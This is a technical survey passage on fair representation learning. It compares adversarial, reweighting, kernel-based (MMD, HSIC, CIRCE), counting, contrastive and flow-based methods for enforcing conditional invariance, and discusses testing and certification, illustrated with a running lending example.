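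A common remedy is to update the adversary several times for each encoder update. Xu and colleagues do this and tune the number of updates. They also replace absolute differences with squared ones, because the original loss often left the adversary with vanishing gradients. They prove that the squared version is an upper bound on the original penalty, so driving it to zero also drives the original penalty to zero, and they report that training converges much more easily. They do not separate the effect of the extra updates from the rest of the method.

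*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also adjusts the training schedule. It uses networks that learn the shape of the function on each connection. It first trains the classifier and adversary independently, then trains them against each other while adapting λ. It also compares several optimisers. Fairness measures improved between the first stage and the second, but the first stage has no fairness penalty, so the comparison cannot show whether an adaptive λ is better than a fixed one.

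A more reliable remedy is to test the encoder with a separate adversary instead of treating the training adversary as evidence. Luo and colleagues train this adversary after the encoder and require the whole confidence interval for the gap between the groups, measured on held-out data, to lie within the chosen limit. This protects against an adversary that has overfitted its training data, but the guarantee still assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible.

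They also discuss an extension to equalized odds. Such a test is harder to pass when each class needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the lender holds back half of its applicants, including 300 repayers from group 0 and 150 from group 1. Even if the adversary flagged 80% of the repayers in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 8 points either way, so the lender could not certify a limit of 5 points among repayers, however good its encoder was.

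### Rare classes

An adversary for a rare class has few examples to train on. In Zhao and colleagues' census data, about a quarter of people have the positive label, an income of at least $50,000, but only 11% of women do. On average, a batch of 512 contains about 19 women with that label, the only women in the batch that the positive-class adversary trains on.

An adversary trained on too few examples can be too strong on the training data as well as too weak on new people. Suppose a logistic adversary with 60 inputs trains to completion on the lender's 900 repayers. By a standard approximation, it would seem to extract about 0.05 bits about A by fitting chance patterns, even if Z were conditionally invariant. That is most of the 0.067 bits that the repayment label holds about A. The encoder is then trained to hide differences that do not exist outside the sample.

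Opinions differ on how serious this is. According to Zhang and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues discuss how an adversary can enforce a constraint even with a very small training sample. Xu and colleagues warn that separate models for each subgroup may overfit. Giving a rare class more weight makes its errors count for more but adds no examples. A single adversary that receives the label can use what it learns from one class in the others, which helps if A leaves similar traces in all of them. If the traces differ, it may miss those in the rare class.

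### Many classes and continuous labels

One adversary per class means ten networks for ten classes, and each trains on a smaller part of the data. LAFTR avoids this by using one network for all classes, but its equal weighting of cells gives great influence to the few people in a very small cell. Xu and colleagues keep the single adversary d(Z, Y) and change the weights. They weight each person by the share of the other group in that person's class. With these weights, the best adversary's advantage over an adversary that ignores Z is

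Σ_y P(Y = y) · P(A = 0 | Y = y) · P(A = 1 | Y = y) · TV_y

For the lender, this is about 0.10 · TV₁ + 0.13 · TV₀. If both groups appear in every class, it is zero exactly when conditional invariance holds. The drawback of the greater stability is that the encoder could reveal A completely in a class where one group is rare and incur little penalty. If one group makes up 1% of a class, the middle two factors in the formula multiply to about 0.01, compared with 0.25 in an evenly divided class.

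Xu and colleagues tested the method by conditioning on variables other than the target label Y, including occupation (14 values) and education (7 values). It produced smaller gaps within each value of the conditioning variable than their adaptation of LAFTR did, most clearly for occupation. When they conditioned on Y, the results were similar to those of earlier methods. Because their adaptation of LAFTR did not give its adversary the conditioning variable, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the new weights.

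The product used by Long and colleagues also grows with the number of classes. A representation with 256 components and 65 classes would give the adversary 16,640 inputs. When the product has more than 4,096 components, they multiply Z and p by separate fixed random matrices to get two vectors of the same manageable length, then multiply those vectors component by component. On average, this preserves the inner products between examples. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses the same kind of fixed random layer to make sound classifiers work across recording devices. The layer limits the size of the adversary's input, but the ideal optimum is still marginal invariance.

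When the label is continuous, such as the amount a borrower will repay, almost no two people share a class. A designer can divide the amounts into bands, but invariance within each band does not guarantee invariance at each exact amount. Alternatively, the designer can give the adversary the exact value of Y. Zhang and colleagues' design needs no change for this, and their proof extends to continuous variables. However, if the adversary is a linear regression, the guarantee covers only linear relationships between Ŷ and A given Y.

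With a continuous label, the designer must estimate P(A | Y) by regression before computing Xu and colleagues' weights, because there are no discrete classes in which to count people. If that estimate is wrong, some dependence between Z and A can go unpenalized. Both methods can in theory handle continuous labels, but neither paper tested this. Zhang and colleagues' equalized-odds experiment used a binary label, and all of Xu and colleagues' conditioning variables were categorical.

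## Weighting by class frequency

A training loss is an average over people, so the most common kinds of people influence it most. In the loan data, group 0 has twice as many repayers as group 1, so an adversary for repayers learns mainly from group 0. Designers can correct for such imbalances by weighting each person's loss by group and class. Four of these weights are easy to confuse because all divide by a frequency. The table gives their values for the lender's applicants.

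| Weight | Formula | Group 0: repayer, defaulter | Group 1: repayer, defaulter | Weighted share of repayers (group 0, group 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight | 1 / P(Y = y) | 2.22, 1.82 | 2.22, 1.82 | 65%, 34% |
| Group weight | 1 / P(A = a given Y = y) | 1.50, 2.75 | 3.00, 1.57 | 45%, 45% |
| Class-mix weight | 1 / P(Y = y given A = a) | 1.67, 2.50 | 3.33, 1.43 | 50%, 50% |
| Independence weight | P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y) | 0.75, 1.38 | 1.50, 0.79 | 45%, 45% |

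Class weights make every class count equally. Group weights make the groups count equally within each class. Class-mix weights give every group an even mix of classes. Independence weights make A and Y independent without changing the overall size of each group or class.

The independence weight equals P(A = a) times the group weight. It also equals P(Y = y) times the class-mix weight. Applying any of these three weights to the whole dataset makes A and Y independent. Applying class weights does not, as the last column shows.

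### Class weights and the head's cut-off

With class weights, the head's error rate becomes its balanced error, the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Zhao and colleagues use this loss for the head in CFAIR, because under equalized odds that sum limits both the groups' error rates and the difference between them.

The weights also change which predictions are best. A head that minimises the plain error rate predicts Y = 1 when P(Y = 1 | Z) is above one half. With class weights, predicting Y = 0 has an expected loss of P(Y = 1 | Z) / P(Y = 1), and predicting Y = 1 has an expected loss of P(Y = 0 | Z) / P(Y = 0). The first loss is larger exactly when P(Y = 1 | Z) is greater than P(Y = 1), so the cut-off moves from one half to the overall share of positives.

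For the lender, the cut-off would move only from 50% to 45%. In the census data that Zhao and colleagues used, 24.6% of people have a high income, so the cut-off would fall to 24.6%. A head trained with class weights should therefore predict a high income for someone with a 30% chance of having one, and it will be wrong for 70% of such people. This explains why CFAIR lost accuracy on the census data. The cut-off hardly moves on COMPAS, where 46.7% of defendants reoffended.

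Class weights do not make the groups comparable. Everyone in a class has the same weight, so the weights don't change what a class-wise adversary learns. They also don't remove the group difference that an overall adversary can use. For the lender's starting encoder, they change the groups' shares with Z = 1 from 56% and 38% to about 59% and 41%, so the gap is still 18 points.

### Group weights and total variation

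Suppose an adversary d works within class y and guesses A from Z. If each of its errors has the group weight, its average loss is

Σ_a P(A = a | Y = y) · [1 / P(A = a | Y = y)] · P(d(Z) ≠ a | A = a, Y = y)

The first two factors cancel, leaving the sum of the two groups' error rates, which is the balanced error. Its lowest value is 1 − TV_y, for the same reason that the largest parity gap is 1 minus the lowest sum of error rates over whole groups.

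Plain accuracy can miss a large difference between groups. For example, a class might have 1,000 people, 900 of them in group 0, and an encoder might assign Z = 1 to 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Best guess for plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 360 | 60 | Group 0 |
| Z = 0 | 540 | 40 | Group 0 |

An adversary scored on plain accuracy always guesses group 0. It is right 90% of the time, the same as without Z, so it gives the encoder no training signal. An adversary scored on balanced error guesses group 1 when Z = 1. It misclassifies 40% of each group, for a balanced error of 0.8, which corresponds to the distance of 0.2. Its plain accuracy is only 60%.

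Plain accuracy can miss much larger differences between groups than this. With a 90% majority, always guessing the majority group gives the best accuracy as long as no value of Z is more than nine times as common in the minority as in the majority. For example, an encoder could give Z = 1 to 5% of group 0, the majority, and 40% of group 1, a distance of 0.35. Among 1,000 people, 45 from group 0 and 40 from group 1 would have Z = 1, so group 0 would still be the best guess for them.

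### How CFAIR uses weighted cross-entropy

Minimising a count of errors is NP-hard for many kinds of classifier, and so is getting close to the minimum. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace each error rate with a cross-entropy that bounds it from above:

P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≠ y, Y = y) / P(Y = y) ≤ CE_y / P(Y = y)

Here CE_y is the part of the average cross-entropy that comes from people in class y. The inequality holds when cross-entropy is measured in bits, because a head that misclassifies someone assigns the true label a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least one bit. Adding the terms for the two classes gives an ordinary cross-entropy with each person's loss multiplied by their class weight, so the program doesn't have to estimate a separate distribution for each class.

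An adversary trained within class y predicts A instead of Y, so the same step produces the group weights. In the census data, these are about 6.6 for a high-income woman and 1.2 for a high-income man.

For the head, the bound works as intended: a low weighted cross-entropy guarantees a low balanced error. For the encoder it runs in the wrong direction. The encoder tries to raise the adversary's balanced error, and a high upper bound on that error doesn't show that the error itself is high. The method's justification is instead that both losses have the same ideal optimum. If the group weights are halved so that they average 1, the lowest cross-entropy that any adversary can reach in class y is

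1 − JS_y

where JS_y is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of Z in that class. Like total variation, this measure is zero exactly when the distributions are the same.

The two measures have different scales. In the class of 1,000 people, a total variation distance of 0.2 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.029 bits. Without group weights, the adversary could still lower its cross-entropy loss by 0.011 bits by adjusting its probabilities, even though its plain accuracy would not improve. With cross-entropy, group weights therefore strengthen an existing signal, in this case by a factor of almost three.

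### Class-mix weights and the two methods of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues compare whole data sources, which play the role of groups, after giving every class equal weight. With L classes, they define the class prior-normalized distribution of group a as

P_N(Z ∈ S | A = a) = (1/L) · Σ_y P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = a)

Class-mix weights produce this distribution, up to the constant 1/L. The total variation distance between the normalized distributions is at most the average of the within-class distances, so conditional invariance requires it to be zero.

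It is not sufficient. Suppose the lender's true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in group 0, but 70% and 30% in group 1. With both classes weighted equally, the shares with Z = 1 are

Group 0: (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50%

Group 1: (70% + 30%) / 2 = 50%

This encoder passes the weighted test perfectly, although each error rate differs by 10 points between the groups. The weighted test compares one average per group, so a shortfall among repayers can cancel an excess among defaulters.

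Li and colleagues use both the class-wise and the weighted comparison in a single method. A kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs, maps each input to a long list of features. The average of these features identifies the distribution the inputs came from. The method looks for a linear transformation of the features that maximises a ratio. The numerator is how far apart the classes lie. The denominator is the sum of how much each class's average varies between sources, how much the normalised overall average varies between sources, and how spread out each class is. The best transformation is the solution of an eigenvalue problem, so the method doesn't need an adversary.

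Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, turn the two comparisons between sources into adversaries. One adversary per class tries to identify the source of each image in that class. A further adversary receives images from all classes, and its loss has the weights

β = N_a / (L · N_{a,y})

where N_a is the number of people or images in group a and N_{a,y} is the number of those in class y. For the lender, β is 0.83 for repayers and 1.25 for defaulters in group 0, and 1.67 and 0.71 in group 1. The encoder's objective adds both kinds of penalty to the usual prediction loss, and a gradient reversal layer handles the updates.

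They also divide each group's total by N_a. Every combination of group and class then counts equally, as in LAFTR, but this adversary does not receive the label.

In theory, adding the weighted adversary to the class-wise ones doesn't change the optimum, but it is meant to reduce overfitting in small classes. Li and colleagues tested each part separately by training on three sources and measuring accuracy on a fourth, unseen one. The table averages their results over the four choices of unseen source.

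| Penalty | Rotated digits | VLCS (photographs) | PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Overall, unweighted | 87.4% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Overall, class-mix weights | 88.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Class-wise | 86.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Class-wise and weighted overall | 88.2% | 69.6% | 68.9% |

The digit results fit the argument about small classes. Each source had only 80 to 160 training images per digit, and the weighted penalty did better than the class-wise one. On PACS, the weighted penalty did worse than both the class-wise and the unweighted penalties. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to larger differences in class shares, which is odd because the weights are meant to correct those differences. These results are weak evidence about how well each penalty matches the distributions, because many of the gaps are under one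 percentage point and the tests measured accuracy on new sources instead of invariance.

### Independence weights

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) study models that rely on a shortcut, such as identifying a bird by the photograph's background. They apply independence weights to both the prediction loss and an overall penalty on differences between the groups. The weights make the data resemble a population in which A and Y are unrelated.

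Everyone in the same group and class has the same weight, so weighting leaves the distribution inside each of these cells unchanged. Writing P° for probabilities in the weighted data,

P°(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = y)

An encoder is therefore conditionally invariant in the weighted data exactly when it is in the original data. Since A and Y are independent in the weighted data, conditional invariance also implies marginal invariance there. For example, the starting encoder gives Z = 1 to 0.45 · 80% + 0.55 · 20% = 47% of each weighted group. Without the weights, the same encoder would be penalized for an 18-point gap between the groups.

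Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, under their assumptions about how the data are generated. Without weights, the best predictor whose accuracy does not depend on the shortcut has a nonzero gap between the groups, so a penalty that forces the gap to zero excludes it. Weighting allows the gap to reach zero without excluding that predictor.

The marginal invariance holds only in the weighted data, so these weights cannot give a lender demographic parity among its actual applicants. Calibration also holds only in the weighted data, where 77% of people with Z = 1 would repay in each group. Among the actual applicants, the figures are 86% and 63%.

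Makar and D'Amour (2022) acknowledge in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* that independence weights don't make the overall penalty sufficient for conditional invariance either. The encoder with rates of 80% and 20% in one group and 70% and 30% in the other now gives weighted shares of 47% and 48%, so the penalty detects one point of a 10-point violation. If the second group's rates were 69% and 29%, both shares would be 47% and the penalty would be zero. With two classes, requiring equal shares under two different class mixes would rule out all such cancellations, but the test is very insensitive when the mixes are similar. Class-wise adversaries use the two most different mixes possible, all repayers and all defaulters.

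### Adding the label to the weighted penalty

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the same weights, written as P(Y) / P(Y | A), with a stronger penalty. They require both Y ⊥ A | Z and Z ⊥ A in the weighted data. The first condition means that A adds no information about the label once Z is known. The second is needed because the representation Z = A would satisfy the first. Together, the conditions are equivalent to making the pair (Y, Z) independent of A, so the penalty is the mutual information between that pair and A.

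This closes the gap left by the weighted overall penalty. In the weighted data,

I(Y,Z;A) = I(Y;A) + I(Z;A | Y)

The weights make the first term on the right zero, leaving only the conditional mutual information. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when conditional invariance holds, provided every group appears in every class. It detects the violation in the exclusive-or example, which the weighted overall penalty misses.

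Puli and colleagues also extend the weights to attributes with too many values to count in a table. In one test, the label Y is whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and A consists of the pixels around the edge of the image. Hardly any two images have the same border, so the researchers train a model to estimate P(Y | A). They compute each image's weight with a model that was not trained on that image, because a model that had memorised the labels would give misleading probabilities.

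In the training images, 90% of the birds appeared on the matching background, and in the test images 90% appeared on the mismatched background. Ordinary training reached 66% accuracy on the test images, and the weighted method reached 83%. A model trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 90%. The comparison with ordinary training does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the penalty.

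They also tried generating new images for chosen combinations of Y and A, which avoids large weights. On the bird photographs, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, possibly because the training set was small.

### The cost of large weights

Weights that divide by the frequency of a group within a class, or of a class within a group, become large when that combination of group and class is rare. If a combination is missing, the formula divides by zero, so Makar and colleagues assume that every combination occurs in the training data.

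Only about 1,100 of the 30,162 training records in the census data describe women with a high income. An average batch of 512 contains about 19 of these women and about 107 high-income men. Group weights give the women half of the total weight in the positive-class adversary's loss, so each woman counts between five and six times as much as each man. One unusual record among the women can therefore change the gradient considerably.

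Makar and D'Amour's experiment on chest X-rays is more extreme. They predict pneumonia, with sex as A, and sampled the training data so that 30% of patients have pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia are women, and 90% of the healthy patients are men. The independence weight is then 6.6 for a man with pneumonia and 0.38 for a woman with pneumonia. A batch of 64 has about two men with pneumonia, who account for 30% of the men's total weight.

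The standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. For estimating an average, the weighted X-ray data are only about as precise as an unweighted sample 40% of the size. The lender would lose much less precision, since its 2,000 weighted applicants would be equivalent to about 1,800 unweighted ones. Makar and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data also grows with the largest weight.

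The alternative, a class-wise penalty, has its own difficulty when a class contains few examples from one group. In the same batch of 64, among patients with pneumonia, it would compare about 17 women with two men. Makar and colleagues point out that with a batch of 16 and 10% positives, the comparison within the positive class would use only about two examples. On bird photographs, models trained with their weighted penalty were far more accurate than those trained with the class-wise one at a batch size of 16, and the class-wise results varied more at every batch size.

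They also compared the methods on chest X-rays. The score in the table is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one.

| Training method | Test data with the training correlation | Test data with no correlation between sex and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighted prediction loss, no invariance penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unweighted overall penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
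| Class-wise penalty, unweighted loss | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weighted loss and weighted overall penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Makar and colleagues attribute the weaker class-wise results to unstable estimates from small batches. But only the weighted method also weights its prediction loss. Weighting the prediction loss alone raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 on data like the training data, so this difference, rather than the form of the penalty, may explain much of the weighted method's advantage on such data. A fairer test would give both methods the same weighted prediction loss. This is possible because independence weights leave the distributions within each class unchanged.

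Makar and D'Amour found that the weighted penalty also came closer to equalized odds on the X-rays than the class-wise penalty, even though only the class-wise penalty targets equalized odds directly. They do not recommend the weighted penalty everywhere, because very unequal base rates make its weights volatile. Small batches make the class-wise estimates volatile, so the better choice depends on the data.

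## Measuring and penalising within-class dependence without an adversary

Instead of training an adversary, the class-wise penalty that Makar and colleagues tested uses a formula to compute a distance between the groups from each batch. This avoids a contest between two networks, and a weak adversary can no longer make the encoder look invariant. But every such formula misses some kinds of dependence, so the finished encoder still needs a separate test.

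### Kernel distances within each class

A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two representations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²). It equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. Within class y, the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the groups is

MMD²_y = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 · (average k between the groups)

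The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the squared distance between the two groups' average feature vectors, where the kernel defines the features. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero exactly when the groups have the same distribution, so computing it within each class and adding the results gives a penalty for conditional invariance.

A simpler kernel can give a distance of zero even when the groups differ. Suppose every repayer in group 0 has Z = 0, while half of those in group 1 have Z = 1 and half have Z = −1. The linear kernel, k(z, z′) = z · z′, compares only the averages, which are both 0, so it gives a distance of zero. The Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 gives 0.35. The Gaussian kernel also detects differences less well if its length scale is poorly chosen. If ℓ is very large, it treats all representations as nearly identical. If ℓ is very small, it treats each one as similar only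 to itself, and the estimate is mostly noise.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the covariance between features of Z and features of A, so it also works when A is continuous. For two groups, with one indicator feature per group, its value within class y is

HSIC_y = 2 · [P(A = 0 | Y = y) · P(A = 1 | Y = y)]² · MMD²_y

When a group makes up 10% of a class, a difference between the groups adds only about an eighth of the penalty it would add if the class were evenly divided.

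The conditional version, HSCIC, measures how far the joint distribution of Z and A at each value of Y is from what it would be if they were independent given Y. With a few classes, this means computing HSIC within each class. With a continuous Y, it takes three regressions on Y: one for the features of Z, one for those of A and one for the two together. Two of these involve Z, which changes whenever the encoder does, so the program has to repeat them on every batch.

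### CIRCE: one regression before training

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, need only the regression that does not involve Z. Their penalty is called CIRCE, for Conditional Independence Regression CovariancE. It rests on a 1980 result by Daudin, which says that Z ⊥ A | Y holds exactly when

E[ g(Z) · (h(A, Y) − E[h(A, Y) | Y]) ] = 0 for all functions g and h with finite variance

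where E is the average. The bracket is a residual, the part of h(A, Y) that Y does not predict. The conditional problem thus becomes a marginal one, in which Z must be uncorrelated with a set of residuals that the encoder cannot change.

For the lender, the average of A is 1/3 among repayers and 7/11 among defaulters. Subtracting these averages from A leaves residuals of 2/3 for repayers in group 1 and −1/3 for repayers in group 0, and 4/11 and −7/11 for defaulters in the same groups. The starting encoder gives Z = 1 to 240 repayers in group 1 and 480 in group 0, and their residuals add up to 240 · 2/3 − 480 · 1/3 = 0. The sum for defaulters with Z = 1 is also zero. The encoder that raised group 1 to 56% gives Z = 1 to 320 defaulters in group 1 and 80 in group 0. Their residuals add up to about 65, so this encoder violates conditional invariance.

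The full method replaces A by kernel features and runs as follows.

1. Before training, regress the features of A on Y, using M people set aside for this purpose.
2. For each person i in a batch of B people, subtract the regression's prediction from the features of A. Call the result r_i.
3. Compute CIRCE = 1 / (B(B − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j k(Z_i, Z_j) · k(Y_i, Y_j) · ⟨r_i, r_j⟩, where ⟨r_i, r_j⟩ is the inner product of two residuals.
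4. Add γ · CIRCE to the head's loss, where γ plays the role of λ, and update the encoder.

The factor k(Y_i, Y_j) gives most weight to pairs of people with similar labels. Without it, dependence in one class could cancel dependence in another. This happens with the generalised covariance measure (GCM) from *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018), which regresses both Z and A on Y and averages the product of the two residuals. For the encoder that gives Z = 1 to 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, and to 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group 1, with equal base rates, the average product is −0.05 among repayers and +0.05 among defaulters, so GCM is zero.

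GCM can also miss nonlinear dependence. In one of Pogodin and colleagues' image tests, Y was a shape's vertical position and A its horizontal position, and the image revealed the square of A's residual. A variable that is symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its own square, so GCM had nothing to penalise. On images where Y and A were unrelated, the encoder trained with CIRCE made the smallest errors, followed by the one trained with HSCIC, while the GCM encoder's errors were much larger. On synthetic data with a 20-dimensional Y, HSCIC failed completely, and GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

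CIRCE depends on an accurate regression, because if some trace of Y remains in the residuals, the penalty discourages Z from predicting Y. Even under favourable assumptions, the error from this step shrinks only with the fourth root of M, so halving it takes 16 times as many people.

### Counting: the plug-in estimate

When Y, A and the prediction are all discrete, we can estimate conditional mutual information by counting. Xu uses this plug-in estimate as a training penalty. Suppose a batch of 100 applicants has the same proportions as the lender's data, and we use the encoder that raised group 1 to 56%, with Ŷ = Z.

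| Class and group | Ŷ = 1 | Ŷ = 0 | Share with Ŷ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers, group 0 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Repayers, group 1 | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Defaulters, group 0 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Defaulters, group 1 | 16 | 19 | 46% |

The estimate compares each group's predictions with those of its whole class. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log₂(p/q) when p is the group's distribution and q is the class's. For repayers both divergences are zero. Among defaulters, 20 of 55 people have Ŷ = 1, or 36%, so

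Group 0: 0.20 · log₂(0.20 / 0.364) + 0.80 · log₂(0.80 / 0.636) = 0.092 bits

Group 1: 0.457 · log₂(0.457 / 0.364) + 0.543 · log₂(0.543 / 0.636) = 0.026 bits

Weighting these by the groups' shares of the class gives (20/55) · 0.092 + (35/55) · 0.026 = 0.050 bits. Defaulters make up 55% of the batch, so the estimate of I(Ŷ;A | Y) is 0.55 · 0.050, or about 0.028 bits.

Chance differences between groups push the estimate upwards. For large samples, Xu gives the average excess as

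K_Y · (K_Ŷ − 1) · (K_A − 1) / (2B)

in natural-log units, where each K is the number of values a variable can take. With 100 people the excess is 0.01, or 0.014 bits, which is half of the estimate above. With all 2,000 applicants it is 0.0007 bits. A weak adversary errs in the other direction.

For training, Xu replaces each yes-or-no prediction with the head's predicted probability and averages these probabilities within each group and class. The penalty can then be zero even when the probabilities are spread differently across groups. If every repayer in group 0 is given a probability of 0.7, while half of those in group 1 are given 0.5 and half 0.9, both averages are 0.7 and the penalty is zero. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would approve all the repayers in group 0 and only half of those in group 1.

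The penalty also applies only to one head's predictions. Extending it to a representation with dozens of continuous components would require estimating probability densities, which takes exponentially more data as the number of components grows.

### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss draws some pairs of representations together and pushes others apart. Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, use two such losses to reduce I(Z;A | Y). They make an altered copy of each text, for example by translating it into another language and back, and write Z′ for the copy's representation. Then

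I(Z;A | Y) ≈ I(Z′;Z | Y) − I(Z′;Z | A, Y)

The first term on the right is the information a copy gives about its original among all texts of the same class, and the second is the same quantity among texts of the same class and group. If the groups differ, knowing the group already narrows down the original, so the copy adds less and the second term is smaller. The difference between the terms approximates the information about A. The error is at most H(Z | Z′, Y), so the approximation requires that the copy and the label almost determine the original's representation.

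To reduce the first term, the encoder minimises the following loss for each text i and each other text j in its class:

−log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ], with k ranging over everything else in the batch

Here τ is a constant called the temperature. This loss draws the whole class together, whatever the group. To increase the second term, the encoder minimises

−log [ exp(z_i · z_i′ / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ], with k ranging only over the same class and group

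This loss keeps a text close to its copy and pushes it away from other texts in the same class and group. Together, the two losses favour mixing the groups within each class.

Low losses do not guarantee a small I(Z;A | Y), because the first loss is a valid proxy for the first term only if similarity between representations reflects how likely one text is to be a copy of the other. The second loss also needs several texts from each combination of class and group in the batch. With only one, the sum over k contains only that text's copy, and the loss is zero regardless of the encoder.

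The contrastive penalty in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* conditions on A, not Y, and reduces I(Z;A), so it enforces marginal invariance rather than invariance within each class.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a network that computes an invertible function. If a designer has a model of the density of X, a flow f gives the exact density of Z = f(X):

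p_Z(z) = p_X(f⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂f⁻¹/∂z|

The last factor corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space. Luo and colleagues cite *Fair Normalizing Flows*, published in 2022, among the methods that offer statistical guarantees on new data. It gives each group its own flow and trains the flows to make the groups' densities of Z match. A class-conditional version would compare the groups' densities separately among repayers and among defaulters. The encoder would need A to select the flow, but it could not use Y, which is unknown for a new applicant. Each group's single flow would therefore have to make the densities match in both classes at once.

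Sometimes no such flow exists. Suppose a credit score follows a bell curve in each class, and the averages for repayers and defaulters lie two standard deviations apart in group 0 but one apart in group 1. A flow is invertible and loses no information, so Z still separates the classes better in group 0. Conditional invariance requires Z to separate them equally well in both groups. As with the long and thin credit files, this would require an encoder that discards information about people in group 0.

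The density formula is exact only if the inputs follow the modelled distribution. If the model of X is wrong for defaulters in group 1, the distributions of Z computed from the flows can match perfectly while the real ones still differ.

### Probing within each class

Checking a finished encoder requires probes trained and tested within each class as well as on everyone. Plain accuracy can again miss a violation. For the encoder that raised group 1 to 56%, the best possible accuracy among defaulters is 64% with or without Z. The table therefore gives the highest possible balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on each group, where 50% is chance.

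| Encoder | Everyone | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting encoder | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Group 1 raised to 56% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Equal base rates, unequal accuracy | 50% | 60% | 60% |

With only the overall score, a reader would reject the one encoder that is conditionally invariant and accept the two that are not.

A weak probe can miss information, so the probe should be more flexible than the adversary or kernel used in training. Preprocessing matters too. *Controllable Guarantees* found adversarial representations from which an ordinary classifier could not predict A. After standard scaling, which gives each component of Z a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary predicted A easily. Many later users' software rescales data routinely, so this failure could happen without a deliberate attack. A designer who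 tries many probes should pick the best on one set of people and score it on another, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

To check whether a score could be due to chance, a designer can shuffle the group labels among the test people of one class and score the probe's guesses again. Repeating this many times shows how high the score gets when Z and A are unrelated within the class. If the real score is higher than 97.5% of the shuffled ones in either class, the designer rejects conditional invariance. With two classes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% at any sample size.

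### Why a continuous label is harder

Shuffling works when many people share each label, but with a continuous label there is hardly ever anyone to swap with. Shah and Peters proved that no other test fully solves this problem. A valid test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever conditionally independent distribution produced the data. When Y is continuous, any such test also detects each kind of dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty. The theorem holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded and A has only two values.

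*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why. Let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of Y, and let Z and A each equal D plus their own independent noise. Z and A are strongly correlated, and Y seems unrelated to both. But Y determines D, and Z and A are independent given D. In a real sample, these data would look just like data in which Z and A are dependent even given Y. Shah and Peters' proof shows that every dependent distribution has a conditionally independent counterpart that a test cannot tell apart from it. A test that limits false alarms on all these counterparts must therefore miss the real dependence.

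As Shah and Peters note, the theorem applies only when Y is continuous. With two classes, a designer can run an ordinary independence test in each and combine the results, though each test has a smaller sample. If the lender had 20 equal classes, each would contain only 100 of its 2,000 applicants. Sorting a continuous label into bands does not solve the problem, because Z and A may both change with Y inside a band, which can look like a violation of conditional independence.

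Tests for continuous labels therefore need assumptions, usually that the distributions of Z and A change smoothly with Y. For GCM, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. A widely used kernel test, studied by He and colleagues, also compares what is left of Z and A after regressing each on Y. With the true averages of the features at each value of Y, the test could be valid and, given enough data, detect any fixed dependence. The difficulty comes entirely from estimating those averages, because errors in the estimates cause false alarms. The test also needs a suitable kernel for Y to detect dependence, but choosing the kernel to make detection more likely tends to increase false alarms.

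He and colleagues also observe that CIRCE is useful as a penalty but is generally a much worse test than the kernel test, so a designer who trains with it should not treat its final value as evidence of invariance.

### Guarantees for new people

To show that a violation is small, a designer needs an upper bound on the gap, because a significance test that finds no violation does not provide one. Luo and colleagues' held-out test does, and their extension to equalized odds applies it to each class separately. If the lender accepts a 10% risk of wrongly certifying an encoder, it can compute a 95% confidence interval for the gap in each class and release the encoder only if both intervals lie entirely within the chosen limit.

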